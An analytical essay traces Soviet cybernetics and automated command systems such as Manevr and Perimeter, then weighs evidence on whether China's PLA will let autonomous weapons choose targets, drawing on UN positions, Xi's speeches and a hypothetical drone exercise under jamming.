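Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. Soviet ideologists denounced it in the early 1950s as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Anatoly Kitov, a military computing specialist, helped rescue it with a paper that Cosmonaut's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022) describes as the first positive reference to the field published in the Soviet Union. He wanted computers to plan the economy and warfare. In 1959 he proposed to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that soldiers and civilian planners share one network of computing centres. He also criticised the defence ministry's slowness, and the Party expelled him.

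The leadership was more receptive to the idea than to the person who proposed it. In 1961 a Party congress adopted cybernetics as a tool for managing the country, according to the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966). The army tried out automated "troop control", the Soviet term for command, in large exercises in 1961 and 1962, as Bogorodskiy and Khabarov recalled in an article the CIA later translated as *The Use of New Technical Means in Troop Control* (1978).

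Two officers, Anureyev and Khabarov, explained the urgency in a secret lecture at the General Staff Academy in 1968, which reached American readers as the CIA's *Principles of the Automation and Mechanization of Troop Control* (1976). They wrote it as an inequality:

T(control) + T(action) ≤ T(critical)

Control time is the time a headquarters needs to gather information, decide and send orders, and action time is the time the troops need to carry them out. After the critical time, the information is out of date and the order no longer achieves its purpose. The lecture applied this to Soviet missiles answering an American nuclear attack, and the table gives the minutes left for the whole control cycle.

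| Source of warning | Time to launch Soviet missile | Attack by Polaris missiles | Attack by Minuteman missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 3 minutes | 12 | 14 |
| Radar | 20 minutes | −5 | −3 |
| Satellites | 3 minutes | 17 | 30 |
| Satellites | 20 minutes | 0 | 13 |

With radar warning and the older missiles, the Soviet leaders could launch too late even if they decided instantly. Satellite warning and faster missiles would make up most of the missing time, and faster staff work could save some of the rest.

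Robert Work attributed Soviet automation to distrust of people, but in their secret writings Soviet officers gave speed as the main reason. These writings are better evidence than a newspaper because officers wrote them for other officers and did not expect foreigners to read them. However, a general lecturing to officers would be unlikely to tell them that the Party distrusted them and wanted computers for that reason.

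### The part of a decision that staffs could calculate

Tatarchenko, an engineer colonel, wrote in a secret 1969 article that gathering information took 65 to 75 percent of the effort of preparing an operation, calculation 20 to 25 percent, and analysis and judgement only 5 to 15 percent. The CIA translated the article as *The Use of Mathematical Methods by Staffs* (1976). Tatarchenko wanted to speed up information gathering and calculation so that commanders had better material for analysis and judgement.

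In his procedure, the commander chose a criterion, such as the probability of destroying a target, and a standard, the value the plan had to reach. The staff then calculated variants and compared them. The typical standard for a small target was about 70 percent, rising to 90 percent if the target included weapons that could attack. If one missile has an even chance of destroying the target, two give a 75 percent chance, which meets the lower standard, but the higher one takes four. The calculation is simple, and the commander's choice of the higher standard doubles the number of missiles.

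Tatarchenko thought commanders often set their standards too high. A nuclear strike that destroyed a quarter of the tanks on the move might also put half the crews and every vehicle radio out of action, so requiring the destruction of more tanks would waste warheads. He recommended working out the most probable situations in advance and keeping the results on index cards, which the staff could adjust once it had real orders. Officers without a computer could use slide rules, tables and nomograms, which are printed charts read by laying a ruler across them. He warned that conclusions reached without calculation could become "subjective", expressing a mild distrust of officers' judgement more than of their loyalty.

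V. V. Druzhinin and D. S. Kontorov carried the idea furthest in their 1972 book *Concept, Algorithm, Decision*. As the title suggests, they believed that a commander starts with an idea and that formal rules can help turn it into a decision. In the CIA's *Review of Decision (A Soviet View)* (1975), an American intelligence officer praised their account of the limits of human memory and perception, which bear on what a commander should leave to a machine. Their programme for making an operational decision reminded him of the "estimate of the situation" that American officers learn. Druzhinin and Kontorov illustrated how people think with characters from *Seven Days in May*, an American novel about generals plotting against their president.

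The reviewer also noticed a contradiction in the book. In one passage a group solves the problem so that one man can decide, while the ending looks forward to group thinking "thanks to automation". Druzhinin and Kontorov seem not to have settled whether computers would strengthen the single commander or make him one member of a team.

### What the Soviet Union built

Anureyev and Khabarov distinguished automatic systems, which people only monitor, from automated ones. The lecture confined automatic systems to weapons and equipment, for example to guide missiles and interceptors to their targets. They insisted that in an automated system, which serves a headquarters, the computer does not replace the commander at any stage. In today's terms, the Soviet army accepted humans on the loop for some weapons and wanted decision support for its staffs.

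Air defence was automated first because an aircraft's speed, height and position are already numbers. By 1968 whole air defence units had automated control. According to the lecture, the relations between a staff's departments were much harder to formalise.

The Leningrad Military District therefore started by automating paperwork. In a secret 1964 article, translated as *A System for the Collection, Processing, and Transmission of Information* (1978), Abramov and Savelyev listed tasks such as counting the warheads needed for a year's training and tracking aviation fuel and food. They also wanted computers to help with exercises, for instance by calculating how many missiles a target required, but they could not plan the flow of information in detail because every exercise was different. According to the 1968 lecture, after two years the district's computers did everyday calculations about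 three times faster than people and cut the labour more than sixfold. This was a real gain, since staffs spent 70 to 80 percent of their time on accounts, plans and records, but the computers did not handle tactics.

The Soviet plan was for an integrated system from regiment to front, a group of several armies. One officer proposed using civilian computers and automating only the front and army levels. An article in a CIA translation (1976) rebuked him and defended purpose-built military equipment at every level. The army took the second approach. According to Military Review's *Maneuver*, the Party and government ordered the system, called Manevr, in May 1964, and the army adopted the part for divisions and regiments in December 1982. Between 1989 and 1991, only individual prototypes of the improved version reached a few districts, academies and headquarters. Because Military Review celebrates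 the project, its account of how little the army received is more convincing than its praise.

A version of the system for the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in eastern Europe, passed its troop trials in 1983. Négyesi (2016), in *A tábori automatizált csapatvezetési rendszer története*, a Hungarian history of the system, writes that planners had cut it from 43 vehicles per division to 26, leaving out the workplaces of several staff officers. The system gathered reports on friendly and enemy troops, passed on orders, and did the laborious calculations that commanders needed to make decisions. Special officers had to translate the information into a form the computers could process. The main computer performed 147,000 operations a second and had 64 kilobytes of working memory, according to the second part of the history (Négyesi, 2017).

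Hungary never fielded it. Négyesi does not judge whether the reasons were political or economic, but most of the difficulties he lists are practical. The programming would have required 90 to 120 people with advanced Russian, whom Hungary did not have. The allies' armies differed in organisation and equipment, and kept one another badly informed. The designers tried to plan 10 to 15 years ahead, which was too far in computing, and personal computers would have made the system obsolete by the time it was ready. He mentions no Party official who feared that computers would take over command. Russia inherited the problem of integration, and an expert cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Armed Forces Await Automated Command and Control* was still urging the army to make its separate artillery and air defence systems work together.

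### One-man command in Moscow and Beijing

By then the Soviet Party no longer divided command between a commander and a commissar. In 1918 it had put commissars beside former tsarist officers, whose orders needed a commissar's signature. It began to merge the two roles in the 1920s as it trained its own commanders. Stalin restored commissars in 1937, during his purge of the army, abolished them in 1940 after the army fought poorly against Finland, and brought them back in July 1941 when the front collapsed under the German invasion. He abolished them again in October 1942, but political officers stayed on as the commander's deputies.

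This settled who gave orders but not how much the Party interfered. According to a CIA paper on one-man command, political officers intervened less while Marshal Zhukov was defence minister. After his removal in October 1957, they reasserted themselves, sometimes irritating commanders. A year later, the Party's Central Committee told the services to strengthen both political work and one-man command.

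The PLA had copied the earlier Soviet arrangement. Its forerunner, the Chinese Red Army, appointed its first commissars in 1929, the Jamestown Foundation notes. In the early 1950s, as Soviet advisers and weapons arrived, some PLA units and academies tried one-man command. Many political officers objected that it pushed the Party committee aside, and the 1954 regulations reaffirmed the committee's collective leadership. In 1958, the year Moscow reaffirmed one-man command, a long CMC conference attacked senior officers for "dogmatism", meaning they had copied the Soviet Union too closely.

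The quarrel was about more than commissars. *New Tensions in Army-Party Relations in China (1965–1966)*, a study in *The China Quarterly*, describes how Mao also rejected Khrushchev's proposal for a unified nuclear command and the Party shifted the army from technical training towards the militia and economic work. It connects the army's resistance with the 1959 purge of the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, though Peng had also criticised Mao's Great Leap Forward.

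The Soviet case is a problem for the reluctance argument, because the Soviet Party watched its officers closely and still spent decades trying to automate their headquarters. But Soviet designers could assume that a single commander chose the criteria and standards. In a PLA unit, the Party committee would have a claim to choose them, and the software would have to serve members who may want different ones.

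### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, seems to be the Soviet system that came closest to letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. It was meant to ensure retaliation if a nuclear attack killed the leadership. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles that the Soviet Union fired 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, identified this as a test of the system, which he believed could launch thousands of warheads automatically once the top commanders were dead.

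Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, called it only partly automatic, and West Hawaii Today (2012) also describes it that way. According to him and other insiders, someone in authority had to switch the system on in a crisis. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions, such as seismic shocks and radiation, and followed what Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction* describes as a series of if-then commands. It also checked whether the General Staff could still communicate. If explosions had occurred and the General Staff could not communicate, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker, who could launch command rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Insiders also recalled that the leadership had rejected a version without a crew.

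On this account, the machine determined whether the country was under attack and whether its leaders were probably dead, and people decided whether to fire. It is unclear how much choice they had. If their orders were to launch whenever the conditions held, they could refuse only by disobeying, as Xu Qinxian did in 1989. A junior officer who had lost contact with Moscow would also have little besides the machine's readings to go on.

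The evidence about Perimeter is thin, consisting mostly of the memories of a few participants and one test that outsiders observed. Blair's first account conflicts with Yarynich's on the most important point. RAND, in a study of accidental nuclear war, calls Perimeter an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. That description is compatible with a crew in the bunker, but a reader could easily assume there was none.

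Insiders also disagreed about why the Soviets built Perimeter. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a *Wired* passage in which Yarynich and another veteran, Zheleznyakov, say the Soviets built it to deter themselves. A leader with a doubtful warning and twelve minutes to act might launch for fear of losing his missiles. If he knew that retaliation would follow anyway, he could wait. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". If he was right, Perimeter guarded against hasty leaders, and it made up for untrustworthy commanders only in that sense. It also gave a few officers in a bunker enormous power, which a ruler afraid of his officers would find hard to accept.

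### Soviet advisers and Qian Xuesen

Soviet advisers gave the PLA staff procedures, regulations and an interest in calculation. They can't have given it automated troop control, because Khrushchev withdrew them in 1960, a year before the first large Soviet exercises. Chinese military publishers later translated Soviet books on command for officers, and the PLA long called its command networks "command automation", a term close to the Soviet one. But the translations and the similar term are weak evidence that the PLA built the systems the books described.

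The same ideas also reached China through Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had worked for the American military. The United States revoked his security clearance during the Red Scare and kept him under partial house arrest. During those years he wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), which became a standard text on automation. In 1955 the United States let him return to China in exchange for eleven captured pilots. On the ship home, according to the MIT Press Reader's *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics*, he and the mathematician Xu Guozhi discussed combining operations research, the mathematics of allocating resources, with socialist planning. He thought these methods had advanced American military logistics during the war.

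Qian then helped to write China's twelve-year science plan. Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics* (2022) credits him with directly helping to include missiles, computers and automation, well beyond what Chinese and Soviet experts had suggested. Some of the influence on Beijing therefore came from American wartime science and went against Soviet advice. Walton (2018) reposted an article claiming that Qian automated China's weapons command and control, letting planners direct thousands of people at once. That sounds more like managing the engineers who built the bomb than commanding troops, so it shouldn't count as a Chinese equivalent of Manevr.

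Qian's more lasting legacy was systems engineering, which treats a spacecraft or a whole defence programme as one system whose parts planners must coordinate. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *A Complex Systems Engineering Undertaking* traces the role of systems engineering in present-day Chinese government. Around 1990 Qian and his colleagues concluded that formulas alone could not handle the most complex systems, such as societies. They proposed combining experts' judgement with computers, with people in the leading role. The PLA Daily slogan that humans plan and AI executes is a cruder version of the same division, but the similarity does not prove that the slogan came from their work.

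### Rules that people wrote

Soviet computers followed rules that people had written. An officer who doubted the computer's answer of four missiles could look up the 90 percent standard, find out who had set it and check the calculation with a slide rule. Current AI learns its own rules from examples, and nobody can look up the standard that made it rank one plan above another. A Party committee could have approved Tatarchenko's tables line by line, but it can't approve a trained model that way.

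The Soviet failure is a poor guide to the PLA's chances. Manevr suffered from weak computers and from the labour of turning staff work into formulas and codes. A modern model can read an untidy report in ordinary language, and Chinese industry makes far more powerful computers than the Soviets had.

In 1968, Anureyev and Khabarov taught that the computer would never replace the commander. That promise had no practical effect then, because no computer of the time could have done the commander's job. PLA writers repeat it today, when it could limit what the PLA does, since the PLA's own researchers have let a machine command a joint campaign in simulation.

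## Signs that the PLA is willing to delegate lethal decisions

Outsiders cannot easily check the PLA's promise that machines will not replace commanders. A drone that chooses its own target can look the same in flight as one controlled by a remote pilot. Kania (2020) warned in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that a weapon's appearance does not readily reveal how autonomous it is.

Her survey also shows how little outsiders could establish at the time. In 2011 the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition, though several came close. The PLA had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy. The designer of the GJ-1 strike drone said it could land by itself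 in unexpected conditions. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones in the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy", but advertisements for exports don't show what the PLA lets its own drones do. Kania's findings are six years old, but it is still difficult for outsiders to establish what the PLA has fielded.

### What makes a sign believable

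Analysts can judge a sign by how hard it would be for Beijing to fake. Speeches are the easiest, since Xi could praise human command and still order drones to pick targets. A diplomatic position is slightly harder because other governments can cite it against Beijing. A regulation is harder again because officers would obey it, even if its main purpose were to impress foreigners. Purchases cost money, and new units take years to train. In an exercise with the radio links cut, drones may crash or hit the wrong target while foreign ships are watching, and in combat a false display could lead to the loss of ships and lives.

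A sign is also useful only if it is more likely under one argument than under the other. A ruler who fears his generals and a ruler who trusts them would both refuse to let software launch nuclear weapons. A promise not to allow this may therefore be sincere without showing whether the ruler trusts his officers.

| Sign, from cheapest to costliest to fake | Reluctance argument predicts | Substitution argument predicts | Evidence by December 2026 |
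|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches and articles | Insistence that people decide | Praise for machines that carry out orders from the top | Both: PLA Daily insists on human commanders, and Xi wants more uncrewed systems |
| Diplomatic positions | Support for a broad ban, which would cost the PLA little | Support only for a ban that spares useful weapons | China would ban only weapons with all five of the traits it lists |
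| Regulations | An officer approves each target, within limits set by a Party committee | Headquarters sets the limits, and local officers cannot change them | In 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to the US directive on autonomous weapons |
| Procurement terms | Weapons that wait for approval and return if they lose contact | Weapons that keep attacking, and take orders directly from headquarters | Public requests cover decision support, sensing and surveillance, among other uses; most of those for autonomous vehicles await study |
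| Organisation and training | Political officers in drone units, and officers who practise refusing a machine's choice | Few operators, with close supervision of technicians | A PLA university was still asking in 2026 how political work should function in unmanned operations |
| Exercises with communications cut | Drones turn back | Drones attack within preset limits | Not established; accounts of the Taiwan exercises show how fast the PLA reacts, not who picks targets |
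| Combat | Officers approve strikes even if targets escape | Machines strike, even where officers would have held back | The PLA has fought no war since 1979 |

Outsiders know least about the signs that require the most investment, partly because the PLA can hide its test ranges but publicizes the speeches it wants people to hear. Beijing also has reasons to deceive in both directions, since it benefits if diplomats think it is restrained and if Taiwan's generals think its drones can fight without a radio link.

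### Xi's call for uncrewed forces

On 30 July 2026 Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system" (Varma 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). This is a clear order to acquire more such systems, but it doesn't specify who will choose their targets. An uncrewed aircraft can still have a pilot on the ground who decides on every shot. Xi also asked for rigorous, combat-oriented testing, which may mean he is unsure that the weapons work.

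Xi had made similar calls at earlier Party congresses. Kania quotes him telling the 2017 congress to speed up military intelligentization. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, quotes his call at the 2022 congress for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Both speeches came before the current purge, so the purge cannot have been Xi's original reason for wanting these weapons, though it may have given him another.

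### The weapons China would ban

China's support for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons depends on how it defines them. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to a UN expert group, lists five traits of an "unacceptable" weapon:

1. It carries a lethal payload.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
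4. It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China proposed a treaty against weapons that have all five characteristics. The treaty would allow other weapons a high degree of autonomy as long as their use complies with the law of war and humans can suspend them at any time. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate these other weapons.

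The thirty drones hunting warships inside a rectangle of sea are lethal. While the link works, the officer can intervene and recall them, so they lack the second and third traits. If the enemy jams the link, nobody can do either, and the drones arguably have three of the five traits. China's ban still would not cover them, because they attack only what they take for warships and their software does not change in flight. But the jammed drones also fail China's test for an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend them. The paper does not explain how to treat weapons that fall between the two categories, and such weapons may matter most in a war with heavy jamming.

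Other definitions are much broader. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The thirty drones would fit that description from launch. The group accepted the wording only provisionally, since no part of the draft is final until the whole text is agreed.

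Kania pointed out that China had already presented the same five traits in 2018. She noted that no army seemed to want a weapon it could not stop, and that indiscriminate killing already violates the law of armed conflict. China was therefore offering to give up weapons that nobody was building. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) finds that Beijing kept this five-trait test through the 2025 sessions, and that the test leaves considerable room for weapons that people only supervise.

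China's position on a ban is mild evidence against the reluctance argument. If the Party were determined never to let machines choose targets, it would lose nothing by accepting a broad ban, which would restrain the United States. But a cautious government might also reject a broad ban because it doubted that the Americans would comply, or because it wanted to keep the option in case it changed its mind. The position suggests that China wants to be free to delegate. It doesn't show that the PLA will delegate, or that distrust of officers is part of the reason.

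China has also been careful about when it would accept binding rules. In October 2025 its delegation supported negotiating a treaty "when the conditions are mature", after countries agree on what to regulate (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). The next month it abstained on a UN resolution that 156 states supported and the United States and Russia opposed (Lieber Institute). China's *Working paper* (2025) for a treaty meeting that November offered general principles and no new definition. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an "irreversible trend" and asked that all relevant weapons remain under human control at all times (Fudan University, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges*, 2026).

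Beijing can take this position safely because other countries are blocking the safeguards. A Xinhua report by 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a Washington Post account that American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the text on the last day of UN talks on AI weapons in September. These would have required people to review targets identified by AI before a strike, and the weapons to work predictably and reliably. The Xinhua article does not mention what the Chinese delegation did.

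In November 2026 governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. The wording China accepts over the next two years will be a better sign of the PLA's willingness to delegate lethal decisions than China's past statements, especially if China has to choose between its five traits and a rule requiring human review of each target.

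The Chinese defence ministry's warning in March 2026 about algorithms with power over life and death was also directed at another country's military. According to Xinhua, it came in response to a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that the US military had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, also objected to countries using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". Criticising the United States commits China to little, and his remarks did not specify when a PLA officer must approve a strike.

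### Agreements with two American presidents

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

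The sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not much of what leads up to it. Software could still detect an apparent attack, estimate how many missiles China would lose and recommend a response. A system like the Soviet Perimeter, as its veterans described it, might also satisfy the wording, since a crew in a bunker made the final launch. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts worry about these earlier steps because AI could shorten the time for decisions, misjudge a situation because of poor or biased data, and give attackers a way to manipulate the system. These military reasons for caution would apply even if Xi trusted every officer in the Rocket Force.

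Two years later Xi and President Donald Trump reached a broader agreement in Shenzhen, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it to CNBC on 20 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Much depends on what "involved" means. An officer who draws the rectangle and launches the drones is involved in every attack they make, although he never chooses a ship. A published rule from both governments requiring a person to approve each target would be a far stronger sign against delegation, because Beijing would have given up an option it has protected at the UN.

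### Questions to ask about a drone unit

A Chinese regulation on autonomous weapons would be better evidence than any of these statements. The American regulation, Directive 3000.09, defines such weapons and governs how the military develops and uses them. In 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese parallel, and the PLA had published no policy on how it tested autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute also finds that China reveals very little about the legal reviews it must carry out on new weapons. The PLA may have secret rules, so the lack of published ones does not prove much. Xinhua's September article reports that Trump ordered a new version of the American directive in June 2026, and that the government had not published it by late September.

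A leaked rulebook or a detailed account of a drone unit could help show which argument is right. The most basic question is who sets the limits for an attack. A Party reluctant to delegate would want the unit's own committee to approve the area, the hours and the types of target, whereas a ruler who distrusts that committee would have headquarters write the limits and lock them. An observer would also need to know whether the committee ever rejects a plan, because if it approves the same standard form before every flight, the people who designed the form have made the decision.

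Who has the power to stop an attack may be even more revealing. China's working paper requires that "human beings" be able to suspend an acceptable weapon, but doesn't specify which people. If the officer at the console can stop the drones, he can refuse an order much as Xu Qinxian did in 1989. Party leaders who bought machines to avoid such refusals would reserve the stop command for headquarters, while leaders reluctant to delegate lethal decisions would give it to the commander and the commissar on the spot. Some armies might allow local stops for safety alone, so a local stop command would be weaker evidence of reluctance than its deliberate removal would be of willingness to delegate.

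Whom the Party punishes after a mistake, such as drones sinking a ferry, would show whom it holds responsible for a machine's decisions. If it punishes the commander who launched the drones, it is treating the machine's choice as his. If it blames the contractor, corrects the software and sends the drones out again the next week, commanders will learn that they can delegate without being punished. One detailed disciplinary notice about such a case would be better evidence than dozens of articles on human responsibility.

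The Party's ordinary structure may not suit drone units, because as few as twenty technicians might operate three hundred armed drones. If the PLA assigned political officers by headcount, these technicians might have only a small group of Party members among them, despite commanding more firepower than a battalion. A commissar in such a unit would suggest that the Party still wants a vetted person near lethal decisions. But his duties matter more than his presence, because he might spend his time watching the technicians and never see a target.

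Analysts could answer some of these questions from procurement terms before a unit exists. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, but an operator using such a system could still approve each attack. A contract that specified what the aircraft should do after losing contact would be much more informative.

### A drone attack under jamming

In a hypothetical exercise off the coast of Fujian, crews on foreign ships watch twelve Chinese drones fly towards five uncrewed target ships. The PLA switches on its own jammers, but the drones keep going and hit four of the targets. A newspaper reports that Chinese drones now choose whom to kill.

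That could be true, but the same attack could have happened in several other ways.

| What may have happened | Who chose the targets | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| A link survived, for example through a relay aircraft or a fibre-optic cable | An operator, during the attack | Proof that no signal or cable reached the drones |
| The drones flew to fixed coordinates | Planners, before launch | Hits on ships that had moved well away from those coordinates |
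| The drones searched for particular ships that officers had picked | Officers, before launch | An attack on a ship that was not on their list |
| The drones chose among the ships in their area | Software, within limits that people had set | Evidence for any of the three explanations above |
| The PLA staged the jamming or the attack | Whoever wrote the script | Foreign measurements of real jamming, and repeated attacks that vary |

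If the jamming used the wrong frequency or too little power, the operators would still control the drones. Foreign ships could record the radio signals around the drones, although they might miss a narrow beam from a relay aircraft. If they established that the link was dead, the exercise would disprove the idea that PLA drones always turn back when they lose contact, but it would not show that the drones had made any decisions themselves.

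The targets were moving. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about nine kilometres in 20 minutes, so a drone sent to the ship's old position would probably miss. A hit would mean that the drone had found the ship by itself. But homing missiles have done this for decades, and the officers might have loaded pictures of all five ships before launch.

The best test would be whether the drones attack a sixth ship that leaves harbour after the link goes dead. If they do, and the ship was not on any list, no person selected it. The PLA would then have delegated the choice of a target at least once, within limits that people had set. This would contradict the strictest version of the reluctance argument, in which the Party never lets a machine choose. A milder version could still be true, because a Party committee might have voted that morning to allow attacks if the enemy cut the link. A paper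 from the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, described autonomous engagement as "usually the last option" for intelligent weapons. The exercise might show that it was still the last option.

The attack also would not show that Xi distrusts his officers. Any army whose drones lose contact has to choose between abandoning the attack and letting them continue, and an army with excellent, loyal officers might make the same choice as one with corrupt officers. Distrust becomes a more plausible explanation when neither jamming nor a need for speed explains the use of software, for example if software chooses among fixed radar sites while the link works and an officer has an hour to decide. Even then, the PLA might simply be saving staff.

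Drones that turned back would be just as hard to interpret. The PLA might have programmed them to return because it rejects autonomous attacks, or because it did not want to sink nearby fishing boats in peacetime. Changing what they do in war might take one line of software, which foreign ships could not see. The GJ-1's ability to land itself raises the same doubt, since a safe landing in peacetime does not reveal the drone's wartime instructions.
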